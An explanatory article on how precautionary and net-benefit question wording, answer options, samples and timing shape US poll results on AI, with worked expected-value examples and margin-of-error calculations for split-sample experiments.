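# How precautionary and net-benefit question wording shapes measured public views on AI

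## What precautionary and net-benefit questions ask

Opinion polls on a new technology tend to ask either whether developers should hold it back until someone has shown it to be safe, or whether it will do more good than harm. Pollsters have asked the public both kinds of question about artificial intelligence (AI), and the results can differ sharply.

*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. It found that 64 percent opposed superhuman AI (AI that outdoes top human experts) either permanently or until it is proven safe and controllable. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 34 percent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm in their day-to-day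 lives, 53 percent expected more harm, and 13 percent offered no opinion.

The institute's item is a precautionary question, which asks whether developers should hold a technology back until they can show it is safe, or slow it because its risks are uncertain. Quinnipiac's is a net-benefit question, which asks whether a technology's benefits outweigh its harms, or whether it will do more good than harm. The two items also cover different subjects. The first is about a future kind of system and the second is about the respondent's own daily life, so someone who likes using a chatbot and dreads superintelligence could answer both without contradicting themselves. Even if both items were about the same subject, they would still call for different judgements.

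To answer a net-benefit question, respondents have to forecast AI's gains and losses and judge which will be greater. A precautionary question is about what to do before those effects are known, and usually about who has to prove what. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a September 2025 poll for the American advocacy group, asked whether AI companies should have to "prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public". A person can say yes without any opinion about AI's total effect on the world, simply because they think the company, and not the customer, should carry the burden of proof. Distrust of the companies is a sufficient reason to think so, and it is common. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

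Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, trace the "precautionary principle" as policy to a 1972 United Nations conference on the environment. They quote a version that says not to go ahead with something new "until reasonably convinced" that it is safe. This version doesn't specify how much convincing is reasonable or what might be lost by waiting.

### A worked example

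Suppose a technology has a 95 percent chance of being safe and yielding 10 units of social benefit, and a 5 percent chance of being unsafe and causing a loss of 100 units. Society can develop it now or wait. Waiting loses 1 unit but reveals whether the technology is safe, so society then develops it only if it is safe.

| | Develop now | Wait, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Safe (95%) | +10 | +10 − 1 = +9 |
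| Unsafe (5%) | −100 | −1 |
| Expected value | 9.5 − 5 = +4.5 | 8.55 − 0.05 = +8.5 |

Developing now has a positive expected value, so anyone who accepts these numbers should tell a pollster that the benefits outweigh the harms. Waiting has a higher expected value, so the same person should also favour delay. These answers are consistent because net-benefit questions compare having the technology with not having it, while precautionary questions compare having it now with having it later, when it is better understood.

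Waiting removes an expected loss of 5 (5 percent of 100), so it is the better choice only if the delay itself causes a loss of less than 5. If the delay causes a loss of 6, waiting is worth 3.5 and going ahead is worth 4.5, so someone who preferred to wait should now prefer to go ahead, even though their view of the technology and its dangers hasn't changed. Most precautionary questions, including the Demand Progress item, don't mention the loss from delay. Respondents have to supply their own figure, and many presumably assume it is near zero.

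If the payoffs in the example stay fixed, people's answers depend on their estimates of the risk. With a waiting cost of 1, delay beats immediate development for anyone who puts the chance of disaster above 1 percent, but the harms outweigh the benefits only for someone who puts it above about 9 percent. People between those two figures should give the "optimistic" answer to the net-benefit question and the "cautious" answer to the precautionary one. People above 9 percent should also give the cautious answer, so the precautionary question combines pessimists and many optimists into one majority, while the net-benefit question separates them. The range between the two figures narrows as the waiting cost rises, and disappears at a cost of about 9.

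Two assumptions in this comparison are questionable. The first is that waiting reveals whether the technology is safe. "Until it is proven safe" may describe a test that even a safe technology would fail, because nobody can prove a general negative about a system with many uses. If society abandons whatever fails the test, and waiting lowers the expected value by 1, then delay beats immediate development only if a safe technology would pass at least 58 percent of the time (9.5 × 0.58 − 1 is about 4.5, the value of immediate development). Below that, a demand for proof is in effect a ban, which the respondent may or may not have meant.

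The example establishes only that the two answers are consistent, not that people reason this way. Few respondents multiply probabilities. But the Quinnipiac poll shows that some people do give both answers. In that poll, 34 percent expected more good than harm, and 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Those shares add up to 120 percent, so at least 20 percent of the sample must have given both answers.

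Palm and colleagues offer a more direct test because they asked the same 1,330 American adults one question of each kind in May 2024. Their precautionary item measured agreement, on a seven-point scale, with a statement that scientists should hold back further AI applications until they understand "all of the problems" that could follow. Their net-benefit item, also on seven points, ran from the risks definitely outweighing the benefits to the benefits definitely outweighing the risks. With other attitudes and background held constant, each extra point of agreement with the precautionary statement went with a net-benefit answer only 0.16 points lower. Otherwise similar respondents at opposite ends of the precautionary scale would therefore differ by about one point out of a possible six on the net-benefit item.

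The link with support for AI's further development was weaker still, at 0.07 points for each step, roughly as expected from the worked example. The estimate is somewhat uncertain because the regression also included a statement about leaving Silicon Valley free to innovate, which probably captures some of the same attitude. The precautionary item also used an agree/disagree format, which has its own problem.

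### How people arrive at an answer

Survey researchers no longer assume, as the argument so far has, that respondents have settled views and report them accurately. *Putting Things in Context* (Chung, Trollip and colleagues, 2022) presents a standard four-step account from the psychologists Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski. Respondents work out what the question means, retrieve relevant material from memory, form a judgement, and fit that judgement to one of the answers on offer. The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued in 1992 that most people have no ready-made opinion on most issues, only a mix of favourable and unfavourable considerations, and that their answers depend on which of these happen to come to mind.

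Much of the effect of wording comes from what it leads respondents to recall. The phrase "until it is proven safe" is likely to remind them of drug trials and recalled products, while "benefits and harms" prompts them to look for something on each side. People who have thought about a subject for years will recall much the same things under either wording. Others will rely on what the question has just suggested, and for AI that must include many respondents. The breadth of the term "AI" adds to the problem. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of polling in North America and Europe, calls AI a varied and shifting concept and finds survey results "heavily dependent on question framing, sampling methods, and timing".

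Chung and colleagues, at the polling firm HarrisX, tested how background information changes survey answers. For each of four topics, they randomly assigned 12,053 American adults to four groups. One group saw only the question, while the others first read neutral, favourable or critical background. Support for the General Data Protection Regulation, a European Union privacy law that few Americans have reason to know, was 45 percent with no background and 69 percent with neutral background. On plant-based meat, support rose only from 32 to 35 percent.

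This suggests, but does not clearly show, that wording matters most where people know least. The share with no opinion on the bare question was almost as high for plant-based meat (42 percent) as for the privacy law (46 percent), and the answer options in the meat experiment had a different form. The *critical* background also raised support for the privacy law, to 60 percent, so respondents did not simply follow the slant of the text. They seem to have taken from it an idea of what the law was for, and then approved of the law.

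Some survey respondents have no opinion on an issue and make one up when asked, which researchers call a non-attitude. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, a review by Kalton and Schuman (1982), describes an experiment in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people about two proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of. Thirty percent gave an opinion, though far fewer did when "no opinion" was among the choices. Other researchers got similar results with an issue that did not exist. Most people have at least heard of AI, so their answers about it still have some value, but a percentage on a specific AI policy may include a fair number of people who first heard of the policy in the question.

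Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Schuman and Presser gave one group the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and another group its exact reverse. If people had responded only to the content, the share agreeing with the original would have equalled the share disagreeing with the reverse. Kalton and Schuman report that 59.6 percent agreed with the original but only 43.2 percent disagreed with the reverse. A poll using only one of the statements could have been off by as much as 16 points, and its published results would not have revealed the error. Precautionary items, like the one in the Palm survey, often ask people whether they agree with a statement, and agreeing is the cautious answer. The usual remedy is a forced choice, in which respondents pick between two stated positions.

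Earlier questions in an interview can also affect answers. In a 1981 experiment, Schuman, Presser and Jacob Ludwig found less support for a general right to abortion when respondents had just answered a question about abortion in the case of a birth defect, probably because people who had already approved of abortion in that case took the general question to be about all other cases. Kalton and Schuman caution that many experiments on question order find no effect, even between closely related questions. In the Demand Progress topline (the published percentages with the exact question text), the item on proving safety comes straight after one on whether AI could help to develop biological or nuclear weapons or blackmail its users. There is no way to tell whether that order raised the share who wanted proof, because every respondent got the same questionnaire.

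### Forbid and allow

The oldest famous wording effect bears closely on questions about holding a technology back. In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked comparable samples of Americans either whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy or whether it should forbid them. Macmillan's textbook figure *It Depends How You Ask* reproduces both questions. Although not allowing something and forbidding it appear to be the same policy, 62 percent would not allow the speeches and only 46 percent would forbid them, while 21 percent would allow them and 39 percent would not forbid them. Rugg thought the word "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties easier to see. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and still found a gap, although Americans had become far more tolerant of such speeches.

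People may answer "forbid" and "allow" questions differently because the two verbs call up different considerations and so lead to different attitudes. Or they may arrive at the same attitude, and the verbs change which answer seems to fit it. Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, set out to separate these two explanations, and in a book the following year she mainly favored the second. "Forbid" sounds like a strong act, so people with mild objections answer no to it. "Allow" sounds like active approval, so the same people answer no to that as well. Her meta-analysis of earlier experiments found the asymmetry on average, but its size varied a great deal from question to question.

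Agreeing that AI "should not be developed until proven safe" means refusing to allow development until then. A poll asking whether the government should *forbid* development until then would describe the same policy, but based on Rugg's evidence, it would probably get less support. Neither figure would be the true level of support, because a yes-or-no question has to count people with mild objections as either for or against.

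### Split samples and the margin of error

All these findings come from split-sample experiments, in which the researcher randomly assigns respondents to different wordings, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. Any gap larger than chance would produce must then come from the wording. Comparing two polls by different firms in different months can't isolate the effect of wording, because the date, the sample and the rest of the questionnaire also differ. Kalton and Schuman caution that there is no outside record to check opinions against, so an experiment can show that answers depend on the wording but usually can't show which wording is better.

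Comparing two question wordings also takes more respondents than people expect. Demand Progress gives a margin of error of ±2.19 points for its 2,000 adults. That comes from the standard formula for a percentage near 50, 1.96 × √(0.25/2,000) = 0.0219, and means that about 95 in 100 such random samples would land within 2.19 points of the true figure. If the 2,000 were split into two groups of 1,000, each given its own wording, each group's percentage would have a margin of about 3.1 points. The difference between the groups would have a larger margin because both percentages can be off, and in opposite directions. The squares of the two margins add, so the margin on the difference would be √(3.1² + 3.1²), or about 4.4 points, twice the margin for the whole survey.

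In the plant-based meat experiment, support was 32 percent in one group of 1,230 and 35 percent in another of 1,254. The 3-point gap could easily be chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about 3.7 points. Comparing the gap with the margin on each figure, about 2.6 points, would make it look as though the background text had worked. The 24-point gap on the privacy law is far too large to raise that doubt. For two groups of similar size, a serviceable rule is to multiply one group's margin by 1.4 and ignore gaps smaller than the result.

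Even the correct margin of error covers only the chance variation from random sampling, and many online polls instead recruit whoever signs up. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, recalls one such opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth; when the Pew Research Center put the question to a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3 percent. A split-sample experiment on an opt-in panel can still isolate the effect of wording among the people who joined it. Applying the result to the public requires the further assumption that their answers would shift by the same amount, which is easier to justify when the effect is large.

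## AI polls set side by side

In the summer of 2025, Verasight asked Americans about "a temporary pause" on developing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67 percent were in favour, 16 percent against and 17 percent not sure. Also in 2025, Ipsos found the public almost evenly split, 42 percent to 41, on whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, an essay from the survey research newsletter Second Raven, contrasts the Ipsos split with a much gloomier result from the Pew Research Center.

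Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52 percent were more concerned and 9 percent more excited (Pew Research Center, 2026). The question measures feelings, so it is neither precautionary nor net-benefit. Someone can be more concerned than excited about AI and still think its benefits outweigh its harms. People can also be both concerned and excited. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about the two feelings separately in March 2026, 80 percent were at least somewhat concerned and 35 percent at least somewhat excited, so at least 15 percent must have been both. Pew's 9 percent counts only people whose excitement is stronger than their concern.

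Several newer polls have asked about AI's overall effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked its question twice in 2026, and its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives both sets of results. YouGov (2026) asked separately about society and about respondents' own lives. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes an October poll that Ipsos ran for ABC News and the Washington Post. In the table, quotation marks show the pollsters' own words, and "left over" means the share not accounted for by the published answers.

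| Type | Poll and date | Question | Sample | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary | Future of Life Institute, 29 Sept–5 Oct 2025 | How superhuman AI should be developed, from never to "as quickly as possible" | 2,000 adults | 64% never or not until proven safe; 16% go ahead; 16% in between | 4% left over |
| Precautionary | Verasight, 30 July–4 Aug 2025 | Support or oppose "a temporary pause" on AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks", until "stronger regulations are in place" | 1,509 adults | 67% favour, 16% oppose | 17% |
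| Net-benefit | Ipsos, as reported by Second Raven, 2025 | "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks" | US adults | 42% agree, 41% disagree | 17% left over |
| Net-benefit | Second Raven, 30 Oct 2025 | Same sentence as Ipsos | 500 adults | 50% agree, 20% disagree | 30% left over |
| Net-benefit | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 17 Feb–20 March 2026 | Whether "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on the U.S." will be positive or negative over ten years | 1,330 adults | 17% positive, 42% negative, 32% equal | 9% |
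| Net-benefit | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 16 June–19 July 2026 | Same question | 1,320 adults | 18% positive, 39% negative, 35% equal | 8% |
| Net-benefit | Quinnipiac University Poll, 19–23 March 2026 | Whether, in "your day-to-day life", AI will "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" | 1,397 adults | 34% good, 55% harm | 11% |
| Net-benefit | YouGov, 31 March–2 April 2026 | Whether "the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society" will be positive or negative | 1,099 adult citizens | 31% positive, 46% negative, 17% neither | 8% |
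| Net-benefit | YouGov, same poll | The same, for "your own life" | 1,099 adult citizens | 31% positive, 28% negative, 28% neither | 12% |
| Net-benefit | ABC News, 9–13 Oct 2026 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 2,545 adults | 42% good, 57% bad | 1% left over |
| Feeling | Pew Research Center, 22–28 June 2026 | Whether AI's increased use "in daily life makes you feel" more excited or more concerned | 3,488 adults | 9% excited, 52% concerned, 37% equally | 1% no answer |

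### Gaps within one question type

Positive answers to the net-benefit questions range from 17 to 50 percent, and negative answers from 20 to 57 percent. The contrast between precautionary and net-benefit questions depends on which results are compared. It is large between Verasight's 67 percent and the even split at Ipsos, but very small between the Future of Life Institute's 64 percent and the 57 percent who thought AI bad for society in October 2026.

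Much of this spread seems to come from the answer options. Within the same two weeks in spring 2026, Quinnipiac and YouGov both asked Americans about AI's effect on their own lives. Quinnipiac found 55 percent expecting more harm than good, while YouGov found 28 percent expecting negative effects. The positive shares were nearly the same, at 34 and 31 percent. Quinnipiac's telephone interviewers offered a choice between good and harm. YouGov's online form also offered "neither," which 28 percent chose, and "not sure," which 12 percent chose. Telephone samples and opt-in web panels differ in other ways too, so the answer options may not explain the whole 27-point gap, but they probably explain most of it.

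The wording of the middle answer may also matter. In early 2026, 32 percent chose Annenberg's middle answer, that the impact is equally positive and negative, while 17 percent chose "neither" in YouGov's question about society. The negative shares in the two polls were 4 points apart, but Annenberg's positive share was 14 points lower. Annenberg's middle answer suits mild optimists who also see dangers better than "neither" does, since "neither" fits people who expect little to happen.

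Mild optimists seem to be common. In the October poll, 17 percent called AI extremely bad for society and 2 percent called it extremely good, so most of the 42 percent who gave a positive answer were only mildly positive. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) reports a different survey, in which most Americans called AI's present impact on society mixed, 35 percent called it negative and 10 percent positive. The two Ipsos results differ even among people who took a side, with 42 percent positive in the October poll and 22 percent in the survey that offered a "mixed" answer.

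Polls that ask nearly the same question can get different results depending on the sample and the date. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults recruited through Prolific, an online pool of survey participants, and weighted the results to match the population. It found that 48 percent expected more good than harm from AI, 31 percent expected more harm, and 19 percent expected an even balance. In a Monmouth University poll three months earlier, 9 percent expected more good, 41 percent more harm, and 46 percent an equal amount of each. Rethink Priorities suggested that Monmouth's description of AI as "computers that can think for themselves" might have made people imagine something hostile.

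The Monmouth and Rethink Priorities polls also asked, in very similar wording, whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was 55 percent at Monmouth and 70 percent at Rethink Priorities. Most of that 15-point difference must have come from something other than wording, so a gap of similar size between any two organisations' polls is poor evidence of a wording effect.

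The polls also differ in what respondents have just read. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm's report on the Future of Life Institute survey, reproduces a description of superhuman AI that respondents saw. They read that proponents expect "enormous benefits", that critics warn of "extreme risks", and that the move from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only weeks. The 64 percent who would hold superhuman AI back had just read these claims.

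Bryson Gillette asked the same people the same question about expert-level AI, which would match skilled professionals without exceeding them. Of these respondents, 57 percent wanted to hold it back, about 7 points fewer than for superhuman AI, and 17 percent wanted nobody ever to build it, compared with 30 percent for superhuman AI. The sample, date and answer scale were identical, so the differences come from the kind of AI in the question. Verasight asked about systems that beat humans at most tasks and Ipsos about "products and services", so the subject probably also explains some of the gap between those two polls.

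Questions about pace are a milder way of asking about caution. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a May poll by YouGov for the *Economist* in which 71 percent thought AI development was moving too fast. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) gives a figure of 64 percent from an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. People who think AI is moving too fast may still want it, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports from a September poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

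In December 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters chose careful development and 2 in 10 chose rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Other pollsters, including Gallup and the American advocacy group AIPI in *AI Toplines* (2026), have also asked people to weigh caution against a drawback or an alternative. These results are hard to compare with Verasight's 67 percent, because Verasight's question doesn't mention anything a pause would give up.

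### What respondents have in mind

Second Raven put the Ipsos question to a census-matched sample of 500 adults on 30 October 2025 to find out what people mean when they answer it. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing. Most had thought of generative tools such as ChatGPT, some of virtual assistants, search algorithms or fitness trackers, and some of a futuristic AI unconnected with anything they used.

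Opinion divided more sharply between people who had thought only about AI's effects on themselves and people who had considered society. In the first group, 62 percent agreed that AI has more benefits than drawbacks and 10 percent disagreed. Among the 36 percent of the sample who mentioned at least some effects on society, 31 percent agreed and 39 percent disagreed. The groups had about 320 and 180 people, so the 31-point gap in agreement is far too large to be due to chance.

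Second Raven concludes that what respondents were thinking about "entirely" determined their answers. The study can't support that because it didn't assign people to think about themselves or about society. People who already dislike AI are more likely to bring up job losses and surveillance, and people explaining an answer they have already given may offer reasons that fit it. The essay also recommends AI-assisted interviews as a better survey method, so its publisher has a stake in the result.

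Its topline also differs a good deal from that of the poll it repeats. Second Raven found 20 percent disagreeing with the Ipsos sentence, compared with 41 percent in the original, and 30 percent neither agreeing nor disagreeing. The essay calls the result familiar, but the benefits led by 30 points in Second Raven's poll and by 1 point in the original. The difference must come from the sample, the date, the answer scale or the surrounding questions, so repeating a sentence exactly does not guarantee a similar result.

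A better test is to ask the same people about both society and themselves. In the October poll for ABC News, 42 percent said AI was good for society and 50 percent said it was good for them personally. In YouGov's poll, the positive share was 31 percent for both society and the respondent's own life. The negative share was 46 percent for society and 28 percent for the respondent's own life, with most of the difference going to "neither" and "not sure". People judge AI more favorably when they think of themselves, but the difference within the same people is much smaller than the one between Second Raven's two groups, at least for positive answers. Some of Second Raven's gap probably reflects differences between people who bring up society and people who don't.

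Asking about a specific field can change whether more people expect AI to help or to harm. Annenberg asked about thirteen areas of life, and 57 percent expected a positive effect on medical research, while 16 percent expected a negative one. For personal privacy and data security, the figures were 6 and 69 percent. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 43 percent expected AI to do more good than harm in health care, and 45 percent expected more harm than good. For education, the figures were 27 and 64 percent. Roser argues that more Americans are negative than positive about AI however pollsters ask. His five surveys support this for questions about AI in general, but it isn't true of medical research, nor clearly of people's own lives. A general question leaves respondents to choose which of these areas to think about.

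### The same people on both questions

Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll is the usual example of asking one sample both types of question. It found that 51 percent supported a pause on certain kinds of AI research and 25 percent opposed it, while 48 percent expected AI to do more good than harm. YouGov had found 58 to 61 percent support for a pause with other wordings. The 51 percent and the 48 percent could in principle be entirely different people, since they add up to only 99 percent, so these figures alone don't show that anyone both expected more good than harm and wanted a pause. Rethink Priorities found that people who clearly expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose the pause.

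In this poll, 51 percent wanted a pause and 31 percent expected more harm than good, so at least 20 percent of the sample wanted a pause without expecting more harm than good. The same subtraction gives a minimum for any poll that asked the same people both kinds of question, as several did in 2026.

| Poll | Cautious answer | Expected harm | Cautious without expecting harm, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
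| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 51% support a pause | 31% more harm than good | 20% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb–March 2026 | 65% say government has done too little to regulate AI | 42% negative for the US | 23% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | 75% want more regulation | 46% negative for society | 29% |
| *Economist*/YouGov, as reported by Tech Newsday, May 2026 | 71% say AI is moving too fast | 51% pessimistic about society | 20% |
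| Quinnipiac University Poll, Sept 2026 | 86% support independent safety standards | 53% more harm than good | 33% |

These shares are lower limits, because there are always some people who expect harm but don't give the cautious answer. In each of these polls, at least a fifth of Americans wanted AI paused, slowed or regulated more without concluding that it would do more harm than good. The first poll had the strongest cautious option, since a pause would restrict developers much more than regulation would, and most of the 2026 items would be compatible with full-speed development under better rules. None of the 2026 polls in the table included both a demand to halt AI until it is proven safe and a plain net-benefit question.

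The Future of Life Institute survey comes closest on the precautionary side. Its respondents rated possible benefits of expert-level AI as reasons to develop it, and the share calling each one a good reason ranged from 57 percent to 83 percent, the figure for curing diseases. Yet 57 percent wanted development of expert-level AI halted until it is safe or never attempted, so at least 40 percent of the sample must have thought curing diseases a good reason to build the technology and still wanted to hold it back. Between 59 and 64 percent called each of the risks a good reason against building it. Respondents could call a benefit a good reason without weighing all the benefits against the risks, so the survey shows that people see both sides but not how many would have called AI beneficial on balance.

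Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) has the most direct figures on how views of AI's net benefit relate to support for regulation. Among people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative, 83 percent said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 57 percent of those who expected an equal mixture of positive and negative effects and 43 percent of those who expected a very positive impact. The very positive group was only about 7 percent of 1,330 people, so its figure could easily be off by 10 points in either direction. Even so, people who expected harm were much more likely to want more regulation, though many enthusiasts wanted it too.

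### Change under constant wording

Some of the difference between an older poll and a newer one may be a real change in opinion. The safest evidence of this comes from questions that pollsters repeated word for word. In April 2025 Quinnipiac found that 44 percent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 38 percent expected more good than harm. By March 2026 the figures were 55 and 34 percent. That 11-point rise in pessimism is more than twice what chance would normally produce between two polls of this size. The share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 percent, so the rise may come partly from people who had been undecided and partly from people who changed their minds. In September, 53 percent expected more harm, which is not a meaningful fall from March.

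Answers to Pew's question about feelings have followed a different path. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows the "more concerned" share at 37 percent in 2021, 38 in 2022 and 52 in 2023, and between 50 and 52 percent since then. Roser notes that the 2021 question came after a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", so the 2021 and 2022 figures aren't strictly comparable. But the share barely moved between those two years and jumped a year later, so the change in wording is unlikely to explain the jump.

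In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found that more people expected good than harm from AI, by 48% to 31%. In 2026, Quinnipiac found the reverse, by 55% to 34%. Together, these results imply a 38-point swing in three years. Pew, however, recorded almost no change in feeling between its 2023 and 2026 surveys, while Quinnipiac's own tracker shows a swing of about 15 points from April 2025 to March 2026. A good part of the apparent reversal probably comes from comparing an online pool with a telephone poll, and a scale that offered an option for equal good and harm with one that didn't.

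YouGov's series is more erratic. The Future of Life Institute cites a March 2025 YouGov poll in which 40 percent expected AI's effect on society to be negative and 29 percent positive. A year later both shares had risen, to 46 and 31 percent. The share concerned that AI could end the human race was 46 percent in an April 2023 YouGov poll that Rethink Priorities describes, 37 percent in March 2025 and 45 percent in April 2026. The sharp rise in concern therefore appears only if the comparison starts in 2025 rather than 2023.

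The overall figure can also hide different trends among political groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose among liberals from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in the latest survey, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 percent. The rise among liberals may have as much to do with politics as with AI itself.

Two more series point to a slower or more recent change. According to Gallup (2026), attitudes in its surveys with Bentley University improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its waves, four months apart. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact went from 42 to 39 percent, well within the margin of error, but opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose by 12 points. People's answers on AI's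 impact in the two waves had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Their reports of how often they used AI were about as steady, at 0.66, so most of those who offered a view in 2026 probably weren't inventing it on the spot. The set of countries in the yearly Ipsos survey has varied, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so its international averages are less useful for tracking change.

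Real growth in concern can't explain most of the gap between the two question types. Verasight and Ipsos both polled in 2025, and Verasight's 67 percent for a pause was 26 points above the 41 percent in the Ipsos poll who saw more drawbacks than benefits. Even at Quinnipiac's pace of 11 points in eleven months, a few months between polls would add only a few points to the share expecting harm. The demand for caution has also grown more slowly than the expectation of harm. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Quinnipiac found that the share saying the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 to 74 percent, a change barely distinguishable from chance, while the share expecting more harm rose by 11 points. The gap between the two shares narrowed from 25 points to 19.

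## Randomised wording experiments on AI

The best-known randomised test of question wording on AI followed an open letter of March 2023, in which more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a pause of at least six months on certain large-scale AI systems. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about the proposal. The question quoted the signatories' fear of "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Sixty-nine percent supported the pause, 13 percent opposed it and 18 percent were not sure.

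### Three versions of the pause question

That question gave only one side of the argument. To find out whether this had affected the result, YouGov polled another 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April, randomly giving each of them one of three versions. All three ended by asking whether they supported or opposed a six-month pause, and differed only in the wording before that.

| What came before the request | Support | Oppose | Left over |
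|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| The letter and the signatories' fears | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| The letter, the fears and the critics' reply | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| *3 April poll: the letter and the fears* | *69%* | *13%* | *18%* |

YouGov concluded that wording "seems to have little effect here", at least for the versions it tried, but its sample was too small to support even this limited conclusion.

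Dividing 1,000 people among three versions of the question leaves about 333 for each. With support near 60 percent, the margin of error is 5.3 points on each figure and about 7.4 points on the difference between two. Weighting the sample to match the population would widen these margins slightly. YouGov therefore could not distinguish a gap smaller than 7 or 8 points from chance. Its largest gap, between the bare question and the one-sided version, was 4 points, which is compatible with a true effect anywhere from 11 points in the same direction to 3 points in the opposite direction.

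The test was even weaker than the 7.4-point threshold suggests. If the letter's arguments had added 7.4 points, half of all experiments this size would have come out below the threshold, because sample results scatter evenly around the true value. Detecting a true 4-point effect four times out of five would take about 2,400 people per version, seven times as many as YouGov had. The 3 April poll, with 20,810 respondents split three ways, was large enough to detect gaps of 2 points.

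The one-sided version in the experiment repeated the 3 April question word for word, but support was 8 points lower. That drop stands out from chance, and wording cannot explain it. Support for the bare question, which left out the letter's arguments, was 57 percent, 12 points below the original 69 percent. In the randomised comparison, only 4 of those 12 points can be attributed to wording, and even those 4 may be noise.

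Something else must account for the other 8 points. The letter was fresh news on 3 April and slightly less so a week later. The second poll also asked about the pause after a series of questions about how humanity might end, from nuclear war to asteroids, while the first had asked just beforehand whether AI would overtake human intelligence. The two samples were probably similar, since 46 percent of each were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race.

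The version with the critics' reply is the most relevant to the difference between precautionary and net-benefit questions, because it told respondents that AI research could "create enormous social and economic benefits", a point that precautionary questions usually leave out. Support for the pause fell by 1 point, which suggests that people can hear about the benefits and still want a pause. This is only weak evidence, because the margin of error was 7.4 points and mentioning the benefits could have reduced support by as much as 8 points.

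### Changing a sentence or a word

An older, larger experiment, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), makes a small effect look more likely than none. In March 2020, the researchers gave 1,936 American adults a short definition of AI. One group then read a sentence saying that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. A second group read one saying that it brings many dangers and could spell the end of humanity, a third read both sentences, and a control group read neither. All participants rated their support for developing AI, publicly funding it and banning it. The researchers reverse-scored the last item and averaged the three on a scale from 0 to 4.

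Support averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the frightening one, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. Only the gap between the hopeful and frightening sentences was statistically significant. Bingaman and colleagues put it at 0.17 standard deviations, which would be about 7 points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. Each sentence alone moved support roughly half as far from the control group's level, perhaps 3 or 4 points, which is about the size of the gaps YouGov found and could not distinguish from chance. A sentence of argument probably does shift answers on AI, but by too little for most polls to detect.

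Bingaman and colleagues also showed some people images of friendly robots or of killer machines from films. The images made no difference by themselves but did in combination with the sentences. Support ranged from 2.70 for the hopeful sentence with images of the voice assistants Alexa and Siri to 2.22 for the frightening sentence with images from *The Terminator* and an *Avengers* film. These are the highest and lowest of sixteen groups of about 120 people each, and picking out the extremes of many small groups exaggerates the gap between them.

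Changing the name of the technology has had less effect. GovAI (2019), a research group then based at the University of Oxford, surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 and randomly varied whether a statement said that "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" should be carefully managed. According to GovAI's *Appendix C*, average agreement was 1.49, 1.46 and 1.40 respectively on a scale from −2 to +2, and the differences were not significant. This null result is much firmer than YouGov's because the experiment was large enough to rule out a gap of more than about 0.2.

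The null result is firm, but the statement was easy to agree with. Across the three versions, 82 percent agreed and only 6 percent disagreed. Few people oppose careful management of anything, and wording can make little difference when nearly everyone accepts a statement.

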